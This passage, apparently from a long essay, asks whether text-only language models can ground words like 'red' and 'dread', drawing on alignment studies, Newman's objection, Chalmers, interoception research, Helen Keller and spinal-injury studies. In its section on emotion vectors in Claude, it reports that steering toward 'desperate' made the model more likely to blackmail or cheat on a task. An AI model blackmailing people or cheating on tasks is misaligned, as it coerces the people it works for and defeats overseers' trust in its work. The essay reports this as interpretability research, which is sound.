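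Matches were also accurate for larger sets of up to about 40 kinds, but the researchers had used the correct pairing to choose kinds whose similarities agreed. A nearly optimal solution was of little use. On one problem with ten kinds, the pairing with the smallest mismatch was completely correct, while three methods that usually stopped at other solutions averaged between 19 and 38 percent correct. Schnaus and colleagues say matching can fail because of symmetry or because some concepts, such as freedom of speech, have no counterpart in images.

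Later methods can align a collection of pictures with captions that describe other pictures. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* by Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) describes a program that groups the pictures and captions into clusters, matches the clusters by their relations, and then refines the alignment. In a test on pictures with known captions, about 15 percent of the captions ranked ahead of the right one on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text, the figure was 0.06 percent. The program thus used the relations to find roughly the right region, but seldom the exact caption. Adding a few correct pairs greatly improved the alignment, much as anchors do on the circle.

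Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that a search of this kind failed in 68 of 105 trials when it used one vision model and one text model. Combining ten models removed all the failures. They also found that the score the search tries to maximize could be high even when the matches were wrong, so a learner with only the score could not be sure it had succeeded.

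How a model learns from text also matters. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that training a text model to predict the next piece of text failed to align it with images, while training on the same texts by another method aligned it well. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, although larger ones have had some success in tests of this alignment.

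Some researchers doubt that the relations among words match those among sights. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compared the similarity of pairs of images with the similarity of their captions and found large differences, even in CLIP models, which are trained to bring the two together. This is compatible with the successful alignments, which needed only rough agreement, but it counts against the idea that the two sets of relations are similar enough to determine every match.

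### The model has only one of the two structures

In all these studies, a researcher uses a program to compare two sets of distances. A text-only model has only the set that comes from words, so it has nothing to match that set with, however irregular the pattern is.

Like a text-only model, a person born blind lacks the pattern of how colors look. But she can compare what people say with the patterns in her sounds, textures, temperatures and bodily feelings. A multimodal model could in principle compare the structure of its text with the structure of its images.

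A defender of text-only models could answer that nobody has to make the comparison. A key may fit only one lock even if no one ever tries it. Likewise, if only one pairing of words and colors fits, "red" may be about red whether or not the model can find that pairing. This answer depends on what counts as fitting, which is the subject of a much older dispute.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. For example, we can label four cups A, B, C and D and assign a number to each pair: 3 for A and B, 4 for B and C, 5 for C and D, 6 for D and A, 7 for A and C, and 9 for B and D. This list defines a relation among the cups with the same structure as the four irregular hues.

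If we claim only that some things stand in some relation with this structure, the cups make the claim true as well as the colors do. Any other four things would too, since we can always write such a list for them. The claim therefore implies little more than that at least four things exist. Irregularity solved the problem of the circle but doesn't help here, because we can copy irregular numbers onto the cups as easily as regular ones.

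One could reply that the relation among the cups is contrived, whereas similarity among colors is real. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, argues that Newman's objection works only if we claim merely that some relation exists. If we claim that the same relation holds on both sides, the claim has real content, and Newman himself suggested this remedy. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also denies that the objection shows that structural knowledge is uninformative.

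These replies defend the studies of alignment, which make substantial claims about how people and models arrange things, but they help less when a model is considered on its own. Researchers asked people how different colors look from one another, so they know what their table of numbers records. Nothing in the distances among a model's vectors shows that they are distances between the looks of colors rather than between sounds or cups.

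*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Newman's objection. On the first, structural knowledge reduces to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, structural knowledge is far from trivial because it covers how objects are related, but it still leaves out which objects they are. Even this milder reading is a problem for the idea that relations alone settle reference, because it leaves open which quality "red" names.

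Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman for a similar conclusion. They think a structural match can help a model's words refer to things, but only together with causal and historical links to those things. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

Another response is to stop looking for a matching. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that meaning comes from the role a concept plays among other concepts, so a model could have much of it without any connection to objects. This fits what models know about color. But on the evenly spaced circle, all four words have the same role, so a theory based on roles alone would have to give them the same meaning. In real language, "red" has a distinctive role because it is linked with blood, fire and stop signs. Those links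 may be enough to distinguish the meanings of "red" and "blue", but they don't explain how either word comes to refer to a color.

### Chalmers on thinkers without senses

Chalmers gives a detailed account of what a mind with structure but no senses could think. He starts with beings he calls pure thinkers, which can think but have never been able to sense anything and have no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case earlier, a floating man who comes into existence in midair with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. Avicenna thinks this man would still affirm that he exists. Unlike a pure thinker, the floating man has senses but is not using them.

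Chalmers doubts that a human born without any working senses would ever develop thought, but he claims that some possible mind could think without them. We can coherently imagine a system that thinks only about arithmetic, and he holds that what we can coherently imagine is possible unless there is a specific reason to deny it. He looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to the senses, the environment or the body, and finds them plausible for some concepts. Seeing may be part of having the full concept of red, and having the concept of water may require some connection with water, but he sees no good reason to say the same of "two" or "plus".

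The argument depends on inferring what is possible from what we can imagine. Chalmers admits that his case is brief and that someone might discover a hidden link between thought and sensing. But critics who think all thought needs the senses have to explain why arithmetic needs them.

A pure thinker could also think about itself, existence and causes. It could hypothesize that the world contains certain quantities governed by certain laws. It could not think about Barack Obama or water in the ordinary way, because nothing connects it to them, though it might describe them as whatever has certain features. Chalmers says such beings are largely "structuralist thinkers", at least about everything outside the mind. With respect to colors, a pure thinker is like the learner who knows the distances around the circle but has no anchor.

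Chalmers then adds language. A pure thinker/talker can understand and produce sentences but has no other contact with the world. It can refer to Obama and water because it got the words from a community in contact with both. To show how much this link matters, he imagines two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. The relations among their words are the same, but each one's "water" refers to the liquid on its own planet. If he is right, relations among words cannot determine reference, and a text-only model can do without sensory anchors only because its words come from people who have them.

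Chalmers argues that language models' lack of senses is not enough to show that they can't think, understand or refer. He doesn't claim that they are thinker/talkers.

Even a thinker/talker, like Mary, would only partly grasp concepts such as red and painful, through structure or deference. From structure it could learn that red is closer to orange than to green, but these relations would stay the same if every color were shifted equally around the color circle. Deference to other speakers fixes which color "red" names but adds nothing about how that color looks. A being with both could talk about the right color and draw the right conclusions about it, which is much of what a blind person can do with color concepts.

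With the word "painful", the blind person and the thinker/talker are no longer in the same position, because she has felt pain. Suppose that feelings lay at equal intervals on a line from agony to bliss. The distances would be the same if the line were reversed, so a thinker could not work out from them which end was which. A thinker/talker could learn from other people that "agony" names the bad end, but the blind person knows from her own body what makes it bad.

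## What signals from inside the body contribute

Blind people feel pain, hunger, breathlessness and a pounding heart through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. Feeling pain helps them understand the word "agony". Many other words, especially words for emotions, describe what people feel this way.

### From the organs to the brain

Interoception starts with receptors in the organs and tissues. In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) list the main kinds that send signals along the vagus nerve:

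| Receptor | What it detects | Some of its locations |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanoreceptor | Stretching of an organ | Gut, lungs, heart and blood vessels |
| Chemoreceptor | Oxygen, carbon dioxide, acidity, glucose | Liver, kidneys, brain |
| Metaboreceptor | By-products of effort, such as lactate | Muscles |
| Thermoreceptor | Internal temperature | Gut, deep tissue |
| Nociceptor | Pain, irritation, inflammation | Lungs, esophagus |
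| Osmoreceptor | Concentration of dissolved substances | Gut, liver |

The vagus nerve runs between the lower brainstem and the heart, lungs, stomach, intestines and other organs. About 80 percent of its fibers carry signals toward the brain, and the rest carry them to the organs. Most of the fibers lack the fatty insulation that speeds signals along other nerves, so their signals are slow and graded, and nearby chemicals can alter them. Signals about pain, temperature and tissue damage mostly travel through the spinal cord instead.

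The vagus nerve's signals converge on the nucleus tractus solitarius, a group of cells in the brainstem that forms a map of the internal organs. It connects to the thalamus, deep in the brain, and to the insula, a folded area of the brain's outer layer. According to *Beyond heartbeats*, the back of the insula may represent the state of the body fairly directly, while the front combines that information with motivation. The brainstem and other regions combine signals before they reach the insula, so the insula is not a single center for interoception.

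Hormones and immune signals carry other information through the blood. A barrier keeps many substances in the blood out of most of the brain, but a few regions lack it. One of them, the area postrema, detects toxins and can trigger vomiting.

### How the brain regulates the body

The brain uses these signals to keep the body alive. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* distinguishes homeostasis, which returns a quantity such as blood oxygen to a fixed level, from allostasis, which changes the level to suit the circumstances. Blood pressure, for example, has to rise and fall with what a person is doing. Allostasis therefore requires the brain to predict what the body will need.

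Eating involves forecasts of this kind. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* explains that after a meal, stretch sensors in the gut provide an estimate of the energy that will soon be available, while the hormone leptin signals the level of longer-term stores. The brain can therefore respond to a meal before the body has turned the food into usable energy.

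In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) propose that the brain's predictions also regulate the body. Suppose someone is about to run for a bus, and her brain predicts a pulse of 120 while signals from her heart indicate 70. The brain could remove the mismatch by lowering its prediction to 70, or reflexes could remove it by raising her pulse to 120. On Seth and Friston's account, the reflexes follow the prediction, which works like a thermostat setting. The brain can seldom make a visual prediction come true this way. If someone mistakes a coat for a burglar, her expectation can't change the coat, so she can only correct the mistake.

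Dread seems to involve the same processes. A person waiting for a medical result may have a racing heart and a tight stomach even though nothing has happened to her yet. Singer and Damasio think bodily changes like these contribute to the feeling of fear.

These signals also affect how people think. *The Mind From Within*, a review by Monti and Aglioti (2026), describes an experiment in which people who were poor at counting their own heartbeats remembered words less well if they had seen them while the heart was contracting. In another study, financial traders counted their heartbeats better than other people did, and the most accurate traders made the most money. Monti and Aglioti caution that tests of this ability may not measure exactly what researchers intend. Even if bodily signals influence memory or risk-taking, that is not evidence that people need them to know what words mean.

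### Are bodily signals a different kind of data?

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that interoception provides "a fundamentally different sort of data" from the other senses because an organism must actively control it to survive. Body temperature has to stay within a narrow range, so the brain must predict it precisely, whereas sights and sounds can vary widely without harm. Training a model on pictures and sound gives it more information about the outside world, but does not give it a body that it must keep within safe limits. Kadambi and colleagues conclude that models need internal states to get beyond statistical associations and generalize as people do.

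The difference between signals from inside the body and the other senses is partly one of degree. A driver on a mountain road also has to keep what she sees within narrow limits to survive. But she can stop driving, whereas her body has to regulate its temperature for as long as she lives.

The conclusion about words needs more support, because a system can regulate a quantity without understanding the word for it. A thermostat controls temperature without understanding "cold". People learn what "pH" means in chemistry class, even though their bodies already regulate the acidity of their blood.

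The failures that Kadambi and colleagues cite are also poor evidence about interoception, because they come from a test of vision. The researchers showed multimodal models human figures made only of dots at the joints. Rotating a figure by 20 degrees disrupted recognition in every model they tried, and one model mistook such a figure for a constellation. They expect better training to help with such tasks, and they acknowledge that existing tests of embodiment cover only interaction with the external world.

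Even if the argument is right, a model can learn that hunger grows between meals, makes people irritable and stops when they eat. Its word "hunger" could also refer to hunger, since reference may depend on other speakers. The argument is mainly about whether the model grasps what the word means. Hunger pushes a person to eat, and a system with nothing to regulate has never been under that pressure. If that pressure is part of what "hunger" means, the model doesn't grasp that part, but it can still describe it correctly, because hungry people write about being unable to think of anything but food.

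The lack of a body may also affect which associations a model produces unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found that models mentioned emotions and internal states less often than people when listing properties of abstract words. When the models were asked directly to rate such qualities, their ratings were much closer to people's.

### How many words people connect with bodily sensation

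In *Interoception* (Connell, Lynott and Banks, 2018), participants rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience what a word names through each of six senses, including "sensations inside the body". In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected similar ratings from 291 Mandarin speakers and added scales for movements of five body parts. The table gives the percentage of words that scored highest on each scale.

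| Highest-rated scale | English (32,229 words and phrases) | Mandarin (3,000 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 74.0 | 47.0 |
| Hearing | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Interoception | 8.6 | 39.1 |
| Touch | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Taste | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Smell | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Movement | Not compared | 3.2 |

In English, interoception was the leading sense for 13.6 percent of abstract words but only 3.0 percent of concrete ones. "Sadness" scored high on interoception and "pink" scored low. "Adrenaline", "jetlag" and "anxiously" scored above 4 on interoception and below 1 on every other sense, so a study of only the five familiar senses would have found that people hardly experience what these words describe.

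Emotion words depended on interoception most. It was the leading sense for 64.0 percent of 547 emotion words, compared with 16.3 percent of other words that were similarly abstract and similarly pleasant or unpleasant. The share was highest for words about fear (86.0 percent) and sadness (85.5 percent), and much lower for anger (40.0 percent) and surprise (38.1 percent).

People might have reported these associations only because the researchers asked an unusual question, so Connell and colleagues looked at how quickly and accurately people had recognized 19,041 of the words in an earlier project. People tend to recognize a word more easily if they connect it strongly with at least one sense. The researchers could predict this advantage much better when they counted interoception as a sense. On every measure, the results were at least 2.8 million times more probable under the formula that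 included it. Readers therefore seem to draw on bodily associations even when nobody asks about them.

The Mandarin figure of 39.1 percent is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the words in their sample, so it doesn't show that Mandarin speakers feel far more of their vocabulary in their bodies than English speakers do. Their participants also gave almost everything a middling score for interoception. The average was 2.56 for all words and 2.25 even for words whose highest score was for sight. Words whose highest score was for interoception averaged only 3.03 for it, compared with an average taste score of 3.93 for words whose highest score was for taste. Some participants may have counted any thought or mood as a sensation inside the body.

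A high rating for a word's link to a sense doesn't prove that a person needs that sense to understand the word. Sight is the leading sense for about three quarters of the rated English words, yet people born blind plainly understand many of those words. They can often rely on another sense, because people can touch or hear much of what is visible.

Interoception looks harder to replace than sight. In Mandarin, 84 percent of the variation in interoception ratings was independent of the other scales, compared with 59 percent for sight. A similar calculation for English gave 52 and 37 percent. These figures show which senses go together in people's ratings, not what a person could learn without one of them. Still, they give some reason to expect that the other senses would make up less well for missing bodily signals than for missing sight.

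### "Red" and "dread" compared

The argument from blindness is less persuasive for words like "dread" than for color words. The table compares what a person born blind can use to learn "red" with what a text-only model can use to learn "dread", on the unproven assumption that the model feels nothing.

| | "Red", for a person born blind | "Dread", for a text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | She has never seen red | It has never felt dread |
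| Close neighbors | She has never seen orange or pink | It has never felt fear or worry |
| Linked experiences | She has felt heat, danger and anger | It has had no racing heart, tight stomach or shortness of breath |
| Information from language | Red is close to orange and is the color of blood and fire | Dread is close to fear, concerns the future and keeps people awake |

A blind person who has never seen red has never seen orange or pink either, so she has no closely similar experience to start from. But she has felt the heat, danger and anger that people connect with red. When she hears that an angry man "saw red", she knows from experience what anger feels like. A text-only model can be told that dread is a heavy feeling in the stomach before something terrible, but it has not experienced heaviness, a stomach or anything terrible.

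The emotion case therefore lacks what makes the color case persuasive. People with reduced bodily signals are a closer parallel to the model, but even they have lived in a body that regulates itself.

Text may be a better source of knowledge about dread than about some colors. People often don't mention familiar colors, but they have to describe dread because nobody else can see it. Novels, diaries and letters describe it at length, including physical signs such as cold sweats and a sinking heart. A model could therefore know more about dread than many blind people know about the colors of animals, yet have no feeling to connect that knowledge to.

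### Barrett's theory of constructed emotion

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion suggests that a language model might have part of what makes an emotion. *A two-tier model of abduction* describes the theory as having two components, core affect and categorization. *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* defines core affect as the mental representation of changes in the body. In categorization, the brain uses concepts and the situation to interpret those changes.

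A person who notices a fast heartbeat and a fluttering stomach before an operation would probably experience them as dread. She might experience much the same sensations as excitement before a first date, or as illness after eating bad oysters. The sensations alone don't determine the emotion, and neither does the concept of dread, because she can think about dread calmly on any other day.

On Barrett's theory, an emotion requires both emotion concepts and bodily changes to categorize with them. A text-only model has been trained on many examples of which emotions fit which situations, so it may have much of the conceptual part. This would explain how it can judge that somebody awaiting surgery probably feels dread. But on this theory it would have no emotion, because it would have no bodily changes to categorize. A blind person has both the concepts and the bodily changes.

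The concepts involved in emotion may also differ between a person and a model. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* quotes Barrett's view that the brain represents the world from the perspective of someone with a body, to support allostasis. On this view, a person's concept of dread would help her brain prepare her heart and breathing for what is coming, while a text-only model's concept helps it predict text.

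The same review argues that Barrett's emphasis on interoception conflicts with evidence against the older James–Lange theory, which holds that we are afraid because we tremble. It favors the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's account, in which emotions are states produced by rewards and punishers, and they guide action toward rewards and away from punishers. On that account, a racing heart matters less to dread, but dread still requires something that can reward or punish whoever feels it.

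### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have found evidence of emotion concepts in one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it, through details such as behavior, dialogue and physical sensations. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity while it processed the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They could use the resulting vector to measure how active that emotion concept was when the model processed other text.

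The emotion vectors differed mainly in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is). Their positions on these dimensions correlated with human ratings at .81 for valence and .66 for arousal. The vectors also reflected more than the emotional words in a sentence. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking Tylenol and being free of pain, and the vector for "terrified" was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

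The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect behavior. They had the model choose between activities from a list of 64, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity a score like a chess player's rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In other tests, strengthening "desperate" made the model more likely to use blackmail or cheat on a task.

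This is strong evidence that Claude has general concepts of emotions and that these concepts help cause its behavior. It is less direct evidence about text-only models, because Claude also takes in images.

A representation of an emotion still differs from a signal sent by a regulated body. A signal from the stomach depends on the stomach's state, whereas the "desperate" vector depends on what the model is processing. The same vectors become active whether the emotion is attributed to the user, a character in a story or Claude itself. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that such models also represent hunger and physical discomfort, but representing hunger doesn't mean that a model needs food. A person whose blood sugar stays far too low may die, but the model has no body that fails if "desperate" stays active.

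Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its emotion concepts lead it to behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They don't claim that it feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise says their evidence concerns emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

Another difference is that human emotions usually last. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's vectors follow whatever emotion is most relevant to the text it is about to produce. The researchers looked for a more lasting emotional state but found no convincing sign of one. They suggest that persistence may be the wrong test for this type of model, because it can retrieve information from earlier text at each step and so needn't keep a state continuously active. That is a reasonable reply about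 persistence, but the model still has no body to regulate.

### Could other internal states do the same job?

Perhaps a system could do without a heart or a stomach if it had internal states that played the same role. Bodily feelings make some outcomes matter more than others and push people to act. Claude's emotion vectors do part of this by changing which activities it prefers. Pleasant and unpleasant emotion concepts tend to have opposite effects on Claude's choices, so the two ends of a line from agony to bliss are not interchangeable. This weakens the argument that relations among feelings can't show which end is the bad one.

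This direction probably comes from human writing, in which people mostly seek bliss and avoid agony. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's preferences were already largely in place before developers trained it to act as an assistant. A person, by contrast, doesn't need to read that pain is bad to pull her hand out of a fire. The choices in the experiment also had no consequences for the model, which only had to answer with a letter.

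Kadambi and colleagues propose a closer substitute for bodily signals, in which a model has variables for energy or temperature that change over time. The model would have to rest or look for "food" to keep them stable, even when this interfered with its task. They cite experiments in which artificial agents helped one another only when the researchers linked the agents' internal states.

In a simulation, programmers could rename the "energy" variable "score" without changing anything the system does. A robot's battery is a better candidate for something like a need, because the robot stops when the battery runs out. Singer and Damasio doubt that current AI is suited even to modeling the mechanisms behind bodily feelings. They think consciousness depends on the slow, continuous mixing of signals between nerves and the surrounding body, which digital systems imitate poorly. They make a good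 case that interoception works differently from a computer, but their claim that consciousness depends on this difference is a hypothesis. Rival theories tie consciousness to how a brain shares or integrates information.

A variable or battery of this kind would give the system a source of information besides text, so it would no longer be a text-only model. It also might not give the system anything like human dread. A robot could work to keep its battery charged and still have to learn from people what they mean by "dread".

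## People who lack more than sight

Some people are both deaf and blind, and others have lost many of the signals from inside their bodies. Both groups should tell us more about a system with no senses or bodily feeling than people who lack only sight do.

### Helen Keller and the word "water"

Helen Keller was born in Alabama in 1880 and lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. She had no formal language until 1887, when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand. At a water pump, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of Keller's hands while the water ran over the other. In her autobiography, excerpted on the KRAB Archive website, Keller recalls realizing that the letters meant "the wonderful cool something that was flowing over my hand".

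Few people can remember grounding a word directly, as Keller does here. But she also describes the moment as "a misty consciousness as of something forgotten". She had heard people talk for nineteen months before her illness, so she may have been remembering language as well as learning it.

After that, much of her language reached her as strings of letters, in books and in her palm. Spelled words have no tone of voice, so they were closer to a text-only model's input than the speech most blind people hear, although she could also feel the hand of the person spelling into her palm.

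In *The World I Live In* (1908), Keller explains how she thought about color. She understood how scarlet can differ from crimson because an orange and a grapefruit smell different. She had an idea of what shades are because she could tell varieties of rose apart by smell, even though they all had the scent of roses. When her cheeks felt hot, she knew she was red. She attributes other associations, such as green with exuberance, to having talked and read so much about colors.

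She learned from the comparison with smells that two things can be of the same kind and still differ. But she needed other people's descriptions to learn how scarlet differs from crimson, or even which of the two is closer to orange.

Keller also imagines losing her remaining senses of touch, taste and smell. She writes that she would then have to take her idea of the universe "wholly from others", and that the objects dear to her would become "formless, dead things". A text-only model does take everything from others. But Keller was imagining the loss of senses she had always relied on, which may be very different from never having had any.

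### The charge of verbalism

Some readers of Keller's first book suspected that she and Sullivan were impostors. According to Harvard Magazine's *Helen Keller* (2004), she wrote *The World I Live In* partly to answer them. Other critics accepted that she wrote her books but thought her visual language was empty. Koffler Arts' *Sometimes faking it is vital in the struggle* recounts that in 1933 the blind psychologist Thomas Cutsforth called it "a birthright sold for a mess of verbiage".

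Cutsforth called this use of words verbalism. According to *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* (Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues, 2012), he thought verbalism seriously impaired blind people's thinking by cutting it off from what they could perceive. He had asked blind children to list the attributes of things he named. Children born blind gave visual attributes in 48 percent of their answers, and children who had lost their sight later gave them in 65 percent.

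The charge against Keller is partly true. One of her most striking sentences describes "branched thoughts" that wave and rustle in place of pines. A critic took it for an intuitive description of nerve cells at work, but a letter to The New York Review of Books pointed out that she was paraphrasing a poem by John Keats. She may still have understood the image, since sighted writers borrow from Keats too, but the example shows how hard it is to judge a writer's experience from a vivid sentence.

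Later research undermined Cutsforth's claim that such language does harm. Chauvey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Millar read pairs of words to blind and sighted children aged 8 to 13, who had to decide whether the words belonged together, as "ball" and "round" do but "snow" and "black" do not. Children born blind got 4 percent of the pairs wrong and sighted children 2 percent, but from the age of ten the two groups did equally well. Millar also observed that sighted people know many things only indirectly. They understand the word "dragon", for example, without having seen one.

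Rosel and colleagues asked blind and sighted children to make up stories and found no difference between the groups in how often they used words for things they hadn't perceived. Both groups used more of these words as they grew older, which suggests that this habit, called verbalism, is a normal part of learning to talk like an adult.

Chauvey and colleagues compared ten adults born blind, ten who had lost their sight later and ten blindfolded sighted adults. When participants described their parents, those born blind used about as many visual words as the sighted, but more words for sounds. When they described a toothbrush, a wallet, a phone and some keys while handling them, all three groups relied mainly on words for touch. The participants born blind used both sighted people's words and words from their own experience, depending on how they had learned about what they were describing.

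Some defenders argued that Cutsforth had misunderstood meaning. Dokecki (1966), in *Verbalism and the Blind*, objected that he had overlooked how words get meaning from other words. DeMott, in *Verbalism and Affective Meaning for Blind, Partially Seeing and Normally Sighted*, found that blind schoolchildren could name fewer of the objects whose names they could define than sighted children could, but gave words much the same emotional meanings. He concluded that blind people learn meanings mainly through associations between words. But the children could also have drawn on their own feelings, since a blind child who has burned a finger can connect the word "fire" with that pain.

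The evidence that blind people use visual words accurately could also help defend a language model against the charge of verbalism, since a model can learn that snow isn't black. Keller's own defense doesn't help a model, because she answered skeptics by describing what she had smelled and touched. One can therefore reject the charge against Keller and still make it against a model.

### Two uses of Keller's case

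In an article for Big Think, the cognitive scientist Christopher Summerfield uses Keller's case to argue that meaning doesn't come only from the senses, though he concedes that the story of the pump at first seems to support the opposite view. He points out that people understand "square root" and "gamma radiation", which they can't perceive, and can reason about a peach the size of a planet. Keller likewise understood "cloud", "birdsong" and "red". Summerfield concludes that words also get meaning from their relations to other words, and that Keller owed much of her wisdom to these relations.

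Summerfield describes two routes to meaning. People can learn from language that spiders go with webs, or they can see a spider sitting in its web. Most people use both routes, but a model trained only on text has just the first. He expects its thinking to be very different from ours as a result, so he isn't claiming that Keller and a model are in the same position.

His examples refute the view that a word has meaning only for someone who has perceived what it names, but Harnad doesn't hold that view. He accepts that people can learn "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". Keller could likewise build an idea of birdsong from the vibrations she felt in people's voices and the small birds she had held. Her case shows that a person can learn a great many words through other words, but not that she could have learned every word that way.

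Summerfield also argues that tying meaning to physical sensation is unjust, because it implies that people with fewer senses understand less of what they say. This is a good objection to Cutsforth, but it is weaker against someone who requires only that some words be grounded in sensation, because Keller easily meets that requirement.

Chalmers objects that Keller, whom people sometimes cite as an example of thinking without senses, kept several of them and wasn't born deaf or blind. The neuroscientist Dwayne Godwin makes a similar point in *Once More, with Feeling*, writing that words let Keller think about things beyond her reach, such as mountains and stars, but that they entered a brain already grounded in touch, smell, movement and vibration.

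Keller's own account partly supports each side. She denies that touch brought her knowledge, and says she began to think only when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me". But she also remembers that before she had any words, when she wanted ice cream, she tasted it on her tongue and felt the freezer turning in her hand. Language seems to have transformed a mind that already had sensations and desires. However, she was writing decades later, and she warns that we may be quite wrong about what we thought as children.

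Laura Bridgman had even fewer senses. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, scarlet fever took her sight and hearing at twenty-six months, and she also lost smell and taste. She came to the Perkins Institution in Boston in 1837, aged seven. The New Republic's *The Marble Cell* reviews a biography whose subtitle describes her as the first deaf and blind person to learn language. Her case suggests that touch, movement and bodily feeling are enough for learning a language, at least for a child who could see and hear for her first two years.

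Teachers of deaf-blind children have deliberately used these remaining channels. In *Awakening to Life*, Meshcheryakov (1974) describes how a teacher first helps the child with everyday tasks that meet bodily needs, such as self-care. Through these tasks, the child learns to think in actions and images. Gestures and words come later, whereas a text-only model starts with words. Meshcheryakov's order may only be the most practical way to teach a child who can't see or hear, so it doesn't show that every mind must learn in that order.

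Keller also writes that she had to notice "the start of fear" and the tension of pain in other people, and compare them with her own experiences, before she could tell what they felt. She could make this comparison because she had bodily feelings, which a text-only model lacks.

### Emotion when the body stops responding

Pure autonomic failure is a disease of the nerves that control the heartbeat, sweating and other automatic functions. It usually begins in middle age. When patients are frightened, their bodies no longer produce the usual rush of changes, so the brain has much less to sense.

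Researchers first used the disease to study how the brain tracks the body. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001) compared brain scans of patients and healthy people to test a theory that the brainstem registers the body's state and that higher regions then represent changes in that state in light of experience. The study started from the view that bodily changes are crucial to ongoing emotional experience.

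*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), a later study of patients with the disease, found surprisingly little sign of this in what they could do. They did as well as healthy people at recognizing emotions in faces, working out what others were thinking, judging social situations, and playing a gambling game in which players must learn to avoid decks of cards that lose money in the long run. They scored worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which may depend more on a person's own feelings. No particular emotion accounted for the difference, and the researchers wanted further evidence before relying on it.

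Even that one deficit may have another cause. In *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure*, Heims, Martin and colleagues (2006) found that patients often had problems with attention, mental speed and planning. They suspect that low blood pressure causes these problems by reducing blood flow to the brain, although the missing bodily responses could also contribute.

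These results suggest that people can know a good deal about emotions without feeling their own bodies respond at the time. The patients had decades of normal bodily responses before they fell ill, however, and the 2004 study suggests that their brains may still be able to simulate the missing signals. A text-only model has no such past to draw on, which limits what the results imply about language models.

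### Emotion after spinal cord injury

A spinal cord injury cuts off many signals from the body below it, so a higher injury usually cuts off more. In *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 men who had been injured 2 to 17 years earlier. He asked them to compare their emotional experiences before and after the injury. The table shows how many men at each level of injury reported weaker feelings.

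| Level of injury (five men each) | Less fear | Less anger | Less sexual excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Upper back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle back | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Lower back | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Base of the spine | 0 | 3 | 4 |

A man with a neck injury dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could hardly reach it, and was surprised that he didn't feel afraid. Another man still yelled and cursed when he saw an injustice, because otherwise people would take advantage of him, but he called it "a mental kind of anger". Hohmann concluded that people can go on acting emotionally after the feeling has faded. If so, angry words are weak evidence of felt anger, even from a person.

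Although some feelings faded, 23 of the 25 men said they now choked up or wept more easily at goodbyes, films and church services. Hohmann thought this might come from mild depression or from adjusting to disability, since the change didn't depend on the level of the injury.

Hohmann was a paraplegic himself and knew all the men, and he used this to get them to talk. Some admitted to him that they had misled an earlier interviewer by saying that little had changed. Perhaps they trusted Hohmann more, but he already expected their feelings to have weakened, and they may have sensed this.

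Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (1991) and got nearly the opposite result. They trained assistants to interview 37 patients and told the assistants that the two theories of emotion were equally valid. Patients recalled similar frightening events from before and after the injury and said which statements applied to each. Some statements described bodily sensations, such as trembling hands, and others described thoughts and urges, such as wanting comfort or having no control over the situation.

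Among the 23 patients who could recall two comparable frights, the average score for bodily sensations was 7.6 both before and after the injury. The score for thoughts and urges rose from 10.8 to 13.1. Patients with higher injuries reported fewer bodily sensations of fear after the injury, as one would expect, but they did not report fewer thoughts and urges. For anger, neither score changed significantly.

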